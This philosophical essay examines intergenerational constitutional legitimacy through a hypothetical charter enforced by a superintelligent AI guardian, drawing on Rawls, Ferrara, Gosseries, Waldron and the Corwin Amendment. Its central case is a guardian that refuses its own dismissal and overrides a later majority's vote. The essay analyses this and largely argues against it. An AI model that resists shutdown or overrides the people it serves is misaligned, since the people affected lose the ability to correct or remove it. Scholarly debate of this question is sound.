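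Relying on an agreement that nobody made has a more general problem, which Ronald Dworkin illustrated in a 1975 essay on Rawls. Suppose that on Monday I do not know what my painting is worth and would have accepted $100 for it. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. You cannot make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, even a weak one.

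The political philosopher Alessandro Ferrara, who builds on Rawls, also thinks it matters who really chose a constitution. In *The Sequential Texture of Democracy* (2024), he imagines an enlightened despot who issues a just constitution and wins the citizens' consent to it. The despot then uses AI and revisionist historians to persuade later generations that a body of citizens created it. Ferrara says observers who knew the truth would hesitate to call the regime a legitimate constitutional democracy, because the story of its founding is false.

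Hypothetical consent is therefore better understood as a way to find out what is fair. If parties in the original position would ban slavery, their reasons are good reasons for the successors to keep the ban, and successors who repealed it would wrong the people they enslaved. But a fair rule does not by itself give anyone in particular the right to enforce it, just as a fair rent does not give someone who doesn't own the house the right to collect it.

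The same test counts against the no-dismissal clause. Only one generation writes the charter and all the others live under it, so a party who did not know his generation would have to assume that he was probably one of the others. He might still accept an irremovable guardian if he feared slavery above all and thought nothing weaker could prevent it, since Rawls's parties pay special attention to the worst outcomes. But one of those outcomes is a serious mistake in the charter that nobody can ever correct, and a guardian that carries out the charter perfectly will carry out its mistaken instructions too.

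### When a limit on one generation protects the next

The philosopher Axel Gosseries doubts that the dead can rule the living, but he has made a case for binding later generations. In *Constitutions and Future Generations* (Gosseries 2008), he calls constitutions double-edged swords because a guarantee that protects later people from earlier generations also restricts their freedom to make their own rules. In *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity* (Gosseries 2014), he asks how far concern for later generations can justify such restrictions. The people a rule restricts and the people it protects may belong to different generations, so a complaint from one generation does not settle what the other is owed.

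Courts have used constitutions to protect future generations. Iñigo González-Ricoy's "Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts" (*Intergenerational Justice Review*, 2016) describes a 1997 case in Chile. The government had allowed an American company to log 270,000 hectares of forest in Tierra del Fuego, a $350 million project. Chile's Supreme Court struck down the approval because it threatened the constitutional right to live in an environment free from contamination, which the court said belonged to future generations as well as living ones.

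An invented example shows when an argument of this kind works. Three generations, A, B and C, live one after another. B can make a choice that gains it 10 units of well-being but takes 30 from C. If B and C lived at the same time, they could bargain. C would give B up to 30 units to prevent the choice, and B would accept anything over 10. But C does not exist yet and has nothing to offer. If A adopts a rule against the choice, the result is roughly what B and C would have agreed to.

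Now suppose C can reverse B's choice by giving up 4 units. C will do so, because losing 4 is better than losing 30.

| What happens | Effect on B | Effect on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B goes ahead and C cannot reverse it | +10 | −30 | −20 |
| B goes ahead and C reverses it for 4 units | +10 | −4 | +6 |

If a later generation, C, cannot reverse generation B's choice, people who did not know which generation they would belong to would ban that choice, whether they cared about the total across both generations or about the one that did worse. If C can reverse it, a ban would prevent an outcome that is better for both generations, in which B goes ahead and leaves C an extra 5 units. Requiring B to compensate C for the damage would protect C and still let B decide.

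The irreversibility clause is therefore justified, but more narrowly than its wording suggests. Taken literally, it would block eradicating a disease, publishing a discovery or having a child, since later people can't undo any of these. The example supports blocking only irreversible choices that impose a serious loss on later people. Refusals can also be irreversible, as when the guardian blocks the only chance to deflect an approaching asteroid.

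The argument depends on knowing that the effect on C is a loss, so it does not extend to the contested-values clause. The successors disagree about whether removing jealousy would be a loss. Some think that people without jealousy would miss part of what makes love worth having, and others think they would simply be spared a great deal of misery. If the first group put the effect at −30 and the second at +30, A's opinion would not settle which was right. If later parents could go back to having children who feel jealousy, the sensible course would be to let some people have children without it and see how those children fared, which a permanent ban would prevent.

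A defender could object that the choice is irreversible for each child, even if it is reversible for humanity. That is true, and it is a good reason for parents to be careful. But parents also choose a child's first language, home and early upbringing, and the child cannot go back and change those either. If irreversibility for the individual were enough to justify intervention, the guardian would have to supervise every family. A refusal by the guardian would also be irreversible for the parents, because they could not wait another century to have children.

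### The charter's own irreversibility

The argument for the irreversibility clause also applies to the charter itself. In the example, A is the generation that adopts the charter, and it gains some reassurance about the future. B and C bear the burden of living under the guardian, and the no-dismissal clause makes this irreversible. If the irreversibility clause had already been in force on the day of the vote, the guardian would have had to block the charter.

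A defender might reply that this irreversible act is worthwhile because it prevents worse ones. A guardian would do little for C if B could dismiss it and then take the 10 units. This is a serious objection to letting a bare majority remove the guardian overnight.

It does not follow that the guardian should be impossible to remove. Suppose that, without a guardian, one generation in ten would make an irreversible choice that benefited it by 10 units and harmed the next generation by 30. Each such choice causes a net loss of 20, so preventing them all would save an average of 2 units per generation. If living under an irremovable guardian harmed each generation by more than 2 units, the charter would do more harm than good, even by its defenders' own measure. *Whose Constitution?* (2019) identifies two such harms from a lasting constitution: later people have less sovereignty, and they may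 have lower welfare because they cannot adapt the rules. It concludes that very rigid constitutions are incompatible with justice between generations.

The real figures are unknown, and the adopters could not estimate them well because the burden on their successors depends on what those successors come to value. The successors can estimate it much better, but the charter prevents them from acting on what they learn. González-Ricoy's survey suggests that constitution-makers have been more cautious. In 2016 he knew of no existing constitution with an unamendable provision for the benefit of future generations.

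*Sovereignty across living generations* (Gosseries 2025) separates three things that earlier people might do: leave later people certain goods and institutions, restrict how later people use them, and claim that later people ought to feel bound. Gosseries thinks justice requires the first and may sometimes support the second, but he rejects the third, which limits what his argument can show about legitimacy. Later people may have good reasons to follow an inherited procedure, such as stability and predictability, without owing obedience to the people who wrote it. They can weigh these reasons and decide for themselves under an ordinary constitution, but the guardian will refuse them whatever they think of the charter's authority.

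### Ferrara's people of many generations

Ferrara disagrees with Gosseries about who the people are. In *Sovereignty Across Generations* (2023), he argues that a people consists of its past, present and future generations, who are all co-authors of its constitution. He calls this view sequential sovereignty. It implies that the voters alive at any moment may not rewrite the whole constitution, because they are only one part of the people. He rejects serial sovereignty, the view that each generation in turn has full power over the constitution. He associates that view with Jefferson, who compared generations to separate nations.

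The living electorate may amend the constitution, but only in ways that every generation, as free and equal, could presumably accept. Ferrara calls this condition vertical reciprocity. Azmanova (2024) explains that it makes the essentials of a constitution "implicitly unamendable", even if no clause protects them. Constitutional courts speak for the people as a whole when they enforce these limits against the living electorate.

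Ferrara worries that serial sovereignty would let each of six successive generations overhaul the constitution, for example by replacing a president with a parliamentary government or abolishing one chamber of the legislature. He thinks such a country would hardly have a constitution. He also worries that a generation with unlimited power could take away the rights of the next. Gosseries replies that constant upheaval might be wasteful and confusing without being illegitimate. He adds that a country could also spend six generations under a terrible system that its founders chose, and nobody would take this as proof that Ferrara's view of legitimacy is wrong.

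If Ferrara is right, the charter looks much more defensible. The guardian would resemble the courts he describes, protecting a people that spans many generations from its currently living members. The successors' four-to-one vote would be a large majority only if we ignored the dead and the unborn.

Santoro (2025), in *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression*, argues that future people cannot be real parties to a reciprocal agreement because they do not yet exist. Living people can take on obligations towards them but cannot bind them to do anything in return. If the living claim that they can, sequential sovereignty may become a way for earlier people to dominate later ones. Galeotti argues that democracies do not need an abstract people made up of all generations to protect them from majority tyranny.

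*Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* describes a looser kind of reciprocity, in which A gives something to B and B gives "back" to C. This plausibly explains why people who inherited a decent world should leave one behind. It shows that B owes something to C, but not that A may decide what B must give or appoint someone to collect it.

Ferrara replies that the living can keep promises to the dead. Earlier generations may have counted on their successors to maintain the constitution, and we blame people who betray a family's legacy even though their ancestors will never know. But the successors made no such promise, and the adopters could not make it for them merely by hoping. Respect for the dead may well be a reason to hesitate before abolishing what they built, but it seems too weak to justify using force to prevent abolition.

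In response to Galeotti, Ferrara also considers limiting how far the people extends into the future. He suggests that it could reach back to the founders but forward only to the grandchildren of the living. If we applied this limit to the charter, reciprocity would be one-sided, because the successors in year 120 would have to respect the adopters' wishes, but the adopters would not have had to consider successors so far in the future.

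Pellegrino, whose article shares its title with Ferrara's book, accepts that generations should treat one another as equals. He argues that Ferrara's theory violates this because it lets the founders write a constitution from scratch but requires everyone later to stay true to the founders' project. On Ferrara's view, a deeper change by a later generation is legitimate only if the generations after it keep accepting the change, so the generation that makes it cannot know at the time whether it acted rightly. Pellegrino calls this the founders' privilege. He would let each generation make an entirely new constitution, provided that it left every other generation the same power.

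Ferrara had already answered a similar objection from the philosopher Francesca Pasquali. He said that founders do not start from nothing, because they too must interpret their community's deeper commitments and find a just way to express them. He also denied that constitutional essentials make later citizens less free. He compared them to the rules of chess, which create the game, rather than to traffic rules, which limit what a driver could otherwise do. A player who cannot move a castle diagonally has lost no freedom, because such a move would not be chess. In the same way, citizens cannot discard their constitution's essentials and claim to be continuing it.

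The comparison with chess works only because people can stop playing. Ferrara acknowledges that nobody forces us to play, and that citizens who no longer care about the shared project can leave it. "They can make a revolution," he writes. Under the charter, the guardian would prevent that, so the comparison does not show that the charter's rules leave the successors free.

Ferrara's theory therefore gives the no-dismissal clause very little support, even though it is friendlier to entrenchment than most. Pellegrino reports that the only will the theory attributes to future generations is a reasonable wish for the same autonomy as earlier ones, and the clause denies them that autonomy. The guardian also leaves people no room to correct it, whereas Ferrara, according to Ballacci (2025) in *Representing the Future*, wants constitutional courts to leave people enough room to correct them later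 by amendment.

Of the other clauses, Ferrara and Pellegrino would both accept the rights clause, since slaves and disenfranchised people have lost their political agency. Both could also accept a version of the irreversibility clause that protected the choices of later people. Ferrara might accept the contested-values clause as part of a people's distinctive project, as he accepts the Italian constitution's rejection of war. Pellegrino would reject it, because allowing people to be born without jealousy takes no power away from later generations. Pellegrino's view seems better, because a project can bind a people together only while they share it, and the successors have learned over thirty years that they don't share this one.

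### People who would not otherwise exist

All these arguments assume that someone can make later generations better or worse off. The non-identity problem, discussed earlier under trusteeship, threatens that assumption because later people may owe their existence to the policy they complain about. Derek Parfit gave the classic account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child.

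Emmelhainz (2018), in *Intergenerational legitimacy and environmental politics*, sets out Parfit's three types of case. A choice may affect the same people who would have existed anyway, the same number of different people, or a different number of people. If B's choice in the earlier example is of the second type, the members of C have lives 30 units worse than other people would have had in their place. As long as their lives are worth living, none of them can say that B made them worse off. A defender who used this reasoning to dismiss the successors' complaints about the charter would also be excusing B.

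One response to the non-identity argument is to stop measuring harm against what would otherwise have happened. Herstein (2009), in *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations*, considers whether people have "threshold interests", which could give them rights despite the argument. The rough idea is that people have a claim not to fall below a certain standard, even if they could not have existed in better conditions. Another response is to use the original position, whose parties choose rules for whoever turns out to live in each generation and so need not know which individuals these will be.

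Complaints about being ruled are easier to defend than complaints about harm. A person does not owe obedience to an arrangement just because he would not exist without it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because a slaveholder pays them to produce one for him. The child would not exist without this agreement, and his life may be worth living. He still has every right to object to being a slave, and it would be absurd for the slaveholder to reply that he should be grateful.

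The vote to adopt the charter affected who would be born. The guardian's refusal in year 120 is different, because the people it refuses already exist and would still exist if it had accepted their dismissal and shut itself down. In Parfit's terms, the refusal is a same-people case for everyone who voted on the dismissal, so they can compare living under the guardian with living without it in the ordinary way.

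Later generations would have a complaint even if they were no worse off. Emmelhainz argues that a government needs legitimacy because it rules people, whether or not it has made them worse off. He concludes that democracies must represent the people their decisions will govern in future, if necessary by letting scientific experts override public opinion on matters such as climate change. Taken on its own, that argument would favour a guardian that stopped one generation from ruining the planet for the next. But the charter also governs later generations, so by the same argument its authority over them depends on representing them too.

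## Basic rights that no later majority may remove

If a man attacks a stranger in the street, a passer-by may pull him away without asking his permission. The passer-by is not the attacker's representative or trustee, and nobody thinks the attacker deserved a vote. If the guardian only stopped attacks, the missing consent of later generations might not matter.

Suppose that in year 120 an epidemic frightens the successors, and a majority votes to put the 5% of people who carry the disease to forced labour for life. The guardian refuses under the rights clause. The argument for its right to do so has three premises:

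1. No majority has the authority to strip people of their basic rights, the few fundamental protections such as those against killing, enslavement and disenfranchisement.
2. Preventing people from doing what they have no right to do takes nothing from them that they are entitled to.
3. Anyone may defend a victim without the aggressor's consent.

It concludes that a guardian which only defends victims needs no consent from the majority it stops.

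This argument does not depend on an agreement that nobody made, or on who adopted the charter, so it does not matter that the adopters are dead. But it supports only the rights clause and, where an irreversible act would kill or enslave later people, the irreversibility clause. Parents who want a child without jealousy are attacking nobody, so the argument does not apply to them unless such a birth wrongs the child, which the successors dispute.

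### Who specifies the rights

Almost everyone accepts the first premise in general terms, but it is hard to say exactly what the rights are. The rights clause blocks any decision to kill anyone, even if the successors want to permit assisted dying or fight a war of self-defence. It also blocks any decision to disenfranchise anyone, which would stop a country from raising its voting age from 16 to 18, since that takes the vote from some people who have it. People who take rights seriously disagree about such cases, and Waldron bases a wider objection to entrenchment on such disagreements.

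Drafters can sometimes agree on a list of rights without agreeing on the reasons for them. *Are There Limits to Constitutional Change?* (Kelbley, 2004) describes how the United Nations commission behind the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights sought practical agreement on rights without first settling their philosophical foundations. The adopters might manage this too. But the reasons for a right show how far it extends, so a list without agreed reasons would give the guardian little help with hard cases, and it would have to supply reasons of its own.

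According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule can bind even the person who interprets it, since what it requires may differ from what that person believes it requires. The encyclopedia quotes a contrary view from Bishop Hoadly, who said in a 1717 sermon before the English king that whoever has the final authority to interpret a law is "truly the Law-giver". New Zealand's courts cannot strike down legislation for exceeding constitutional limits, so its Parliament judges for itself whether it has kept within them. The rights clause could bind the guardian in the same way. But New Zealanders can vote out a Parliament that interprets its limits too generously, while later generations cannot vote out the guardian.

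### What a defender may do

The second premise holds only for acts that violate someone else's rights, as enslaving people clearly does. People often have a right to act badly in other ways. A man who cuts his sister out of his will from spite acts wrongly, but anyone who burned the will to stop him would be taking away a freedom he is entitled to.

Even then, the argument may justify each rescue without yet justifying a permanent power to intervene. If a neighbour kept a rifle trained on you day and night, and would fire only if you tried to murder your family, you would still object to the rifle, even though you have no right to murder them and might never try. Political philosophers call this domination, which means being exposed to a power of interference that you cannot control, whether or not anyone uses it. The guardian could reverse any decision the successors make, and only its own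 reading of the charter limits it to the decisions it is supposed to reverse.

The third premise permits the guardian to defend victims, but it does not make the guardian their only or permanent protector. Permission to defend a victim comes from the victim's rights, so everyone has it. The guardian would have it even if nobody had voted for the charter, and so would a court, a neighbouring country or a different AI that the successors had built for the purpose.

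Defenders must also use no more force than they need, and no more than the threat warrants. If the successors' own courts would strike down the forced-labour law in time, the guardian should leave it to them. If one paragraph of a long budget takes the vote from a minority, the guardian should block that paragraph and let the rest pass. These limits restrict a strong defender more than a weak one. A frail man may hit a teenage attacker with a stick if he has no gentler way to stop him, but a wrestler who could hold the boy with one hand may not. A superintelligence would usually have gentler methods available, such as exposing the plan or helping the victims to leave, so it would seldom have to overrule a whole population.

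A competent person can usually refuse help. A passer-by may not rescue a dying patient who asks a doctor to end her life, yet the rights clause as written would block a decision to let the doctor do it. Samuel Freeman, who defends constitutional courts, takes a stricter view of political liberties. Kelbley quotes him calling liberties such as freedom of thought "inalienable" and describing a people's attempt to give them up as "constitutional suicide". He has a point, because a people that gives up its liberties also takes them from dissenters and children. But if everyone affected has freely agreed, stopping them is no longer defence against an aggressor and needs another justification.

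Each person can waive only their own protection, so the four-fifths who voted to dismiss the guardian could give up its protection for themselves, but not for the fifth who wanted to keep it. That minority has a claim to effective protection of its basic rights, but if the successors can provide this in another way, it has no claim to this particular guardian on terms that bind everyone forever.

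### Self-government as a basic right

The charter treats the vote as a basic right, since its rights clause forbids disenfranchisement. International law does the same. Article 25 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers participation in public affairs and the right to vote, according to a United Nations list of comments on human rights treaties.

If people have a basic right to govern themselves, the argument for the rights clause also applies to the adopters. No majority may take that right from other people, and even a unanimous vote does not justify taking it from people who are not yet born. Stopping the adopters would have deprived them of nothing they were entitled to. Anyone may defend the victims without the adopters' consent, so later generations may defend themselves by switching the guardian off.

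Later generations keep most of their political power, since they still elect governments and pass budgets. The rights clause already limits what they may decide, but it rules out only choices that would violate somebody's rights, and dismissing the guardian does not in itself violate anyone's. If they cannot dismiss it, they are like a colony that elects its assembly but cannot vote out its governor. Such a colony is not self-governing, even if the governor rarely interferes.

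A better argument for the no-dismissal clause is that attackers may try to remove the guardian first, as a gang that plans to kill a man may begin by getting rid of his bodyguard. If a majority wanted to dismiss the guardian in order to enslave the people who carry the disease, the dismissal would be part of the attack, and the guardian could refuse it on the victims' behalf for as long as the threat lasted. But the clause requires the guardian to refuse dismissal no matter who asks or why. The successors who voted for dismissal after the dispute over jealousy were not planning to enslave anyone. Some later population might, but that possibility doesn't justify an irremovable guardian now, just as the possibility of murder doesn't justify locking up every adult.

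Even theorists who favour permanent limits on majorities have trouble with this clause. According to Kelbley, one of them, Walter Murphy, thinks a people could not validly abolish constitutional democracy, even if a charismatic leader promised them prosperity during a slump. The vote on the charter was close to this case, but with a machine as the leader and safety as the promise. William Harris, another theorist Kelbley discusses, allows a sovereign people to remake its whole constitution, provided it keeps its ability to rethink the constitution later. The adopters gave up that ability on behalf of everyone who came after them.

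### Germany's eternity clause

The best-known unamendable clause is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which protects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, including human dignity and democracy. Its drafters had seen the Nazis strip the Weimar constitution of its force. They could not guarantee that this would never happen again, but they could prevent anyone from presenting it as a lawful amendment.

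Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law shows that a country can entrench basic rights without taking self-government away, since the article also protects democracy. Living judges interpret it, and its force depends on living Germans continuing to respect it. Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers disagree about what this means now. Some regard Article 146 as obsolete because it was meant to allow for a new constitution after reunification. Others think it still offers a lawful route to a new constitution, perhaps even one containing changes that Article 79(3) would rule out as amendments.

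On the second reading, the German people may replace their constitution, but they have no moral right to enslave anyone under the new one. A guardian could likewise stand down when the successors adopted a new constitution, and it or anyone else could still defend anyone the successors then attacked.

Even this clause protects more than basic rights, since it also forbids abolishing the country's division into states or the states' part in making federal law. Few people would say that a citizen of a unitary country such as Denmark lacks a basic right, though federalism may be a good safeguard against dictatorship. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court now also relies on the clause to limit European integration, a use its drafters did not have in mind. If drafters who had just lived through a dictatorship added an institutional preference to a list of rights, the adopters might easily do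 so too.

### Treaties and newly independent states

International lawyers face a similar problem when one state replaces another and they must decide whether the old state's treaties bind the new one. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no procedure for withdrawal, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors it, concluded in *General Comment 26* (December 1997) that a state that has joined cannot leave. The committee argued that the drafters had omitted a procedure on purpose, because they had included one in a separate protocol negotiated at the same time. It also argued that the rights "belong to the people living in the territory", who therefore keep them even if the government changes, the state breaks up, or a later government tries to take them away.

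Most treaties do not bind a former colony in this way. Under Article 16 of the *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978), a newly independent state need not keep a treaty in force merely because it applied to the territory before independence. Lawyers call this the clean-slate rule. The new state may choose to join most multilateral treaties by notifying the other parties. *Separate Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, written for the International Court of Justice, relates the rule partly to "the psychology of newly won independence".

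Both positions are disputed. Dumberry (2015) describes succession to treaties as one of the most controversial issues in international law, and only 22 states had ratified the 1978 convention by May 2016. But the combination is attractive as a moral model. If Jefferson was right to compare generations to independent nations, later generations are like a former colony whose old rulers signed the charter. They may discard the contested-values clause and the no-dismissal clause, but people keep their basic rights.

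The convention also separates a duty from the document that records it. Under Article 5, a state that is free of a treaty must still fulfil any duty in it that international law imposes independently. The successors likewise have a duty not to enslave anyone, whether or not the charter is in force. Article 12 preserves some obligations attached to territory, but not those under treaties that allow foreign military bases there. The guardian is very like such a base, since earlier rulers installed it and the inhabitants cannot order it to leave. On this model, the ban on slavery would still bind the successors, but they would not have to keep the guardian.

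*General Comment 26* gives little support for a permanent guardian, even where it favours permanence. The committee can tell a government that it is violating people's rights, but it cannot overturn the government's laws. The rights it protects include taking part in public affairs, so if the comment's reasoning applied to the charter, the adopters would be like a government trying to take that right away from the people who hold it.

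### Rawls on invalid amendments

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls asked whether a constitution can have permanent limits that its text does not mention. Suppose two-thirds of both houses of the United States Congress propose an amendment that would repeal the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and religion, and set up a state religion. Three-quarters of the states then ratify it. Rawls argued that the Supreme Court could hold the new amendment invalid, even though it was adopted exactly as Article V of the Constitution requires.

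Rawls's argument, which Kelbley sets out at length, begins with the purposes of amendments. Some adapt the Constitution's values to new conditions or extend them to more people, as the amendment giving women the vote did. Others repair faults in institutions. Repealing the First Amendment and replacing it with its opposite would do neither, and he called such a change "constitutional breakdown, or revolution in the proper sense".

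Many American lawyers disagree. The legal scholar Walter Dellinger points out that Article V makes only two express exceptions and otherwise lets Congress propose, and the states ratify, any amendment they like. He regards Article V as a domesticated version of the right to revolution, so he would not fault an amendment for being revolutionary. Christopher Eisgruber argues that a people's freedom to make political choices must include the freedom to choose badly. This argument is persuasive when the people who choose also bear the consequences, but much less so when a religious majority's choice takes away a minority's freedom of worship.

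Even if Rawls is right, his argument gives the charter only limited support. He says that two centuries of successful practice restrict what can count as an amendment, "whatever was true at the beginning", not that the founders had the power to bind everyone after them. Later Americans gave the First Amendment this status by relying on it while they had a procedure for repealing it. The charter has no such history on the day of the vote. The successors might value the rights clause in the same way by year 120, but their silence is weak evidence that they do while they cannot repeal it.

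Rawls's court would only refuse to call the removal of a basic right an amendment. Citizens could still remove the right by revolution, as Ferrara also allows, whereas a superintelligent guardian would prevent the revolution.

Long practice is also an uncertain guide to which clauses deserve protection. By 1861, people had held slaves in English-speaking North America for more than two centuries. Rawls says the amendments after the Civil War brought the Constitution closer to its original promise of equality. That is a good answer, but it relies on equality as the standard, not on how long a practice had lasted.

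### The Corwin Amendment

When the United States Constitution took effect, Article V protected two subjects from amendment. No amendment may remove a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, and none could affect the slave trade before 1808. *Stopping Time* (Bryant, 2003) recounts that John Rutledge of South Carolina had said he could never agree to let states with no interest in slaves alter the articles about them.

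Seven southern states had left the Union after Abraham Lincoln's election, and in 1861 Congress sought a compromise by trying to protect slavery. Thomas Corwin, an Ohio Republican, proposed an amendment to prevent any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including that of "persons held to labor or service". The text did not use the word "slavery". The House vote of 123 to 71 fell just short of the necessary two-thirds, but the amendment passed the next day by 133 to 65. The National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* gives the Senate vote as 24 to 12, exactly two-thirds. In his inaugural address, Lincoln said that he had "no objection" to its "being made express and irrevocable", according to Ohio Civil War Central's *Corwin Amendment*. Ohio and Maryland ratified it, as did a convention in Illinois whose vote may not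 have been valid, but the Civil War ended the attempt.

Supporters of the Corwin Amendment argued much as a defender of the rights clause might. David Kilgore of Indiana said he was willing to see the principle "engraved upon the Mountain rocks, to endure for all time". Representative Stanton of Ohio believed that control over slavery belonged to each state. He expected the free states to have enough votes soon to amend the Constitution, so he thought the slave states needed protection from "the progress of public opinion". He was proposing to shield a minority, the slaveholding states, from a future majority.

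The senators disagreed about whether the Corwin amendment could bind anyone. Stephen Douglas thought that only a unanimous vote of the states could undo it. Benjamin Wade replied that one convention cannot bind the next. Bryant sides with Wade, arguing that the convention of 1787 could limit amendments because it was a revolutionary body acting outside the existing law, and that another revolution could still overturn even its constitution. Corwin's supporters claimed only the ordinary power to amend, which later Americans could have used to repeal the amendment.

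In December 1865 the states finished ratifying a different Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. A guardian enforcing Corwin's version would have stopped them, and nobody could have acted on Wade's argument even though it would have been just as sound.

### Which kind of clause

I-CONnect's *The Unamendable Corwin Amendment* warns that a procedure for entrenching rights can also serve "less noble ends". People seldom think their own ends are ignoble, so those who adopt an unamendable clause need some way to tell whether it is more like a ban on slavery or more like the Corwin Amendment's protection of slavery.

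Sincerity doesn't help, because Kilgore may well have been sincere. A large majority helps only if it includes the people the clause will burden. Corwin's amendment needed two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but nearly four million enslaved people had no say. The charter did better, since every living adult voted for it, but their successors also had no say.

A more useful test is whose power a clause protects. A ban on slavery stops some people from holding power over others, whereas Corwin's amendment would have stopped people from ending that power. Anyone at risk of enslavement can appeal to the ban, but enslaved people, whom Corwin's amendment would have burdened most, could not have appealed to it for anything. By this test, the rights clause is a protection, while the no-dismissal clause is closer to Corwin's amendment because it protects the guardian's power over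 the successors. The contested-values clause is harder to classify. It restrains parents for their children's sake, but people disagree about whether it benefits the children at all. Like Corwin's amendment, it is also meant to withstand changes in moral opinion.

The test works only if the drafters notice everyone a clause affects. Senator Edward Baker of Oregon hoped for emancipation, but he told the Senate that he was "of the white race" and loved its interests best. The adopters may also be overlooking someone. The rights clause protects "anyone", and later people might conclude that this should include some animals, as earlier people came to recognise the rights of human beings whom their laws had treated as property.

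People could see the wrong in Corwin's amendment at the time. Senator Lyman Trumbull of Illinois agreed with his colleagues that Congress had no power over slavery in the states, but he refused to vote for the amendment. "No human being shall ever be made a slave by my vote," he said. Any enslaved person could have explained the problem to Congress. A founding generation can therefore learn a great deal by asking the people whom a clause will leave under someone else's power. It cannot ask those who are not yet born, so it has a strong reason to leave them able to object and to act on their objections.

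The adopters also have a reason to doubt themselves. Suppose, generously, that they have a 90% chance of being right about each of the charter's four clauses, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that they are right about all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so they have roughly a one in three chance of making at least one mistake permanent. They can be much more than 90% sure that slavery is wrong, but that does not make them any surer about the other clauses.

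A ban on slavery also needs permanent entrenchment less than Corwin's amendment did. If the successors repealed the rights clause, slavery would still be wrong, but its victims might lack a defender strong enough to help them, which is a good reason to make dismissing the guardian slow and difficult. Corwin's amendment had no such moral justification, so without permanent entrenchment it could have protected slavery only until enough people changed their minds.

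## Waldron's objection from persisting disagreement

Even people who take rights seriously disagree about abortion, hate speech and how far religious freedom extends, and writing rights into a constitution does not settle those disagreements. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, argues that a democratic society should settle them by voting, and that judges should not have the power to overrule the result. He objects to courts that, like the United States Supreme Court, can refuse to apply a law they think violates rights. The argument is stronger against the guardian, which would overrule people more thoroughly than any court.

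The objection grew out of his attack on the Ulysses model, which Kis and Rothwell both describe. It has four premises:

1. Binding people in advance respects them only if it blocks a lapse, such as a decision they would make in a panic.
2. A later majority that wants to change an entrenched rule usually holds a considered view.
3. People disagreed about the matter in equally good faith when their predecessors made the rule.
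4. When people need a common decision and disagree about what it should be, each of them has a claim to an equal say.

If these premises are true, entrenchment lets an earlier majority overrule a later one, although the earlier majority had no better claim to decide. It does not usually save a people from its lapses.

Waldron does not deny that whole countries sometimes panic. According to Kis, he thinks some delay would be enough to deal with this, and he rejects the "predatory view of human nature", on which majorities will crush minorities whenever they get the chance. Rothwell reports him as saying that anyone who accepts the comparison to Ulysses "is an idiot". The legal philosopher Wil Waluchow replied in an article subtitled "An Idiot Defends".

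An example illustrates the third premise. Suppose that 60% of a country's founders wanted to ban same-sex marriage and 40% did not, and that a century later the figures have reversed, though nobody has become irrational. As Kis explains Waldron's point, only the distribution of views has changed, and there is no reason to treat the first count as the people's genuine opinion and the second as an aberration.

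This premise can hold even though every living adult voted for the charter. They voted to ban redesigning human nature, and the ban does not mention jealousy. Waldron thinks that people who draft bills of rights choose bland words to get around disagreements they cannot resolve. Some of the adopters would probably have called removing jealousy a redesign, and others would have called it medicine. When the guardian refuses the successors' vote, it takes one side of a dispute that the adopters never settled. If the adopters had agreed about jealousy, the third premise would be false, but a defender would still have to explain why the adopters' opinion should outrank that of people who had argued about the question for thirty years.

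### The argument without Ulysses

Only the first premise concerns self-binding. A defender who admits that the adopters and the successors are different parties, and so gives up the Ulysses model, no longer has to answer it. The other three premises still apply, since the successors hold considered views, disagree in good faith, and need some way to decide.

The objection is stronger if we reject the idea that a people is a single agent across the centuries. With that idea, one could argue that later generations took part in the founding decision as members of the same people. Without it, they took no part, which leaves them worse off than the 40% in the example above, who were outvoted at the founding but did have a vote.

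A defender might try to satisfy the fourth premise by counting the votes of the dead. Suppose that 8 billion adults adopted the charter, and that 10 billion successors vote four to one to permit children without jealousy. If the adopters' votes still count, and count against permission, the guardian's side wins by 10 billion to 8 billion. But for Waldron, the people with a claim to an equal say are those whom a decision will bind or burden, and a decision in year 120 can no longer bind the adopters. Counting the dead also would not support a permanent ban, because if another generation of 10 billion voted the same way, permission would win by 16 billion to 12 billion.

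The fourth premise applies only where people need a common decision. Waldron says a society doesn't need one on the meaning of *Hamlet* or the value of a contemplative life. If jealousy is like these questions, each family can decide for itself and the guardian has no reason to interfere. But if children's interests make it a public matter, as some successors believe, the successors need a common decision and each has a claim to a say in it.

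### The society Waldron has in mind

Waldron does not claim that his argument holds everywhere. He limits it to what he calls the core case, a society that meets four assumptions:

- Its democratic institutions, including a legislature that all adults elect, are in reasonably good order.
- Its courts are in reasonably good order too.
- Most of its citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
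- Those same people disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what rights there are and what they require.

The first assumption does not require perfect elections or just laws. The second is a concession to his opponents, because it means the society could run judicial review if that were a good idea. He also assumes the society has a bill of rights, since he is tired of hearing that people who oppose judicial review must not care about rights.

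The fourth assumption matters most. Waldron thinks people who share a commitment to free speech can disagree about its central cases as well as its marginal ones. Two people may both regard free speech as essential to the debate about racist speech, and both regard that debate as a central one, yet disagree about whether a ban is acceptable. He allows that one of them may be objectively right. But neither can show it in a way that the other could not reasonably deny, and the society still has to have some law on the subject.

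Waldron argues that some people's proposal to let a legislature's decision stand unless it violates rights cannot work as a procedure, because people disagree about whether the decision violates rights. The rights clause has the same defect beyond clear cases such as slavery. The successors would need a procedure that both sides could accept before they knew which side would win.

### Right answers and the right to decide

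Waldron divides the reasons for choosing a decision procedure into outcome-related reasons, which concern how likely the procedure is to produce good decisions, and process-related reasons, which concern who is entitled to make them. If a child misbehaves on a bus, for example, the parent is entitled to decide on the punishment, even if another passenger would probably decide better.

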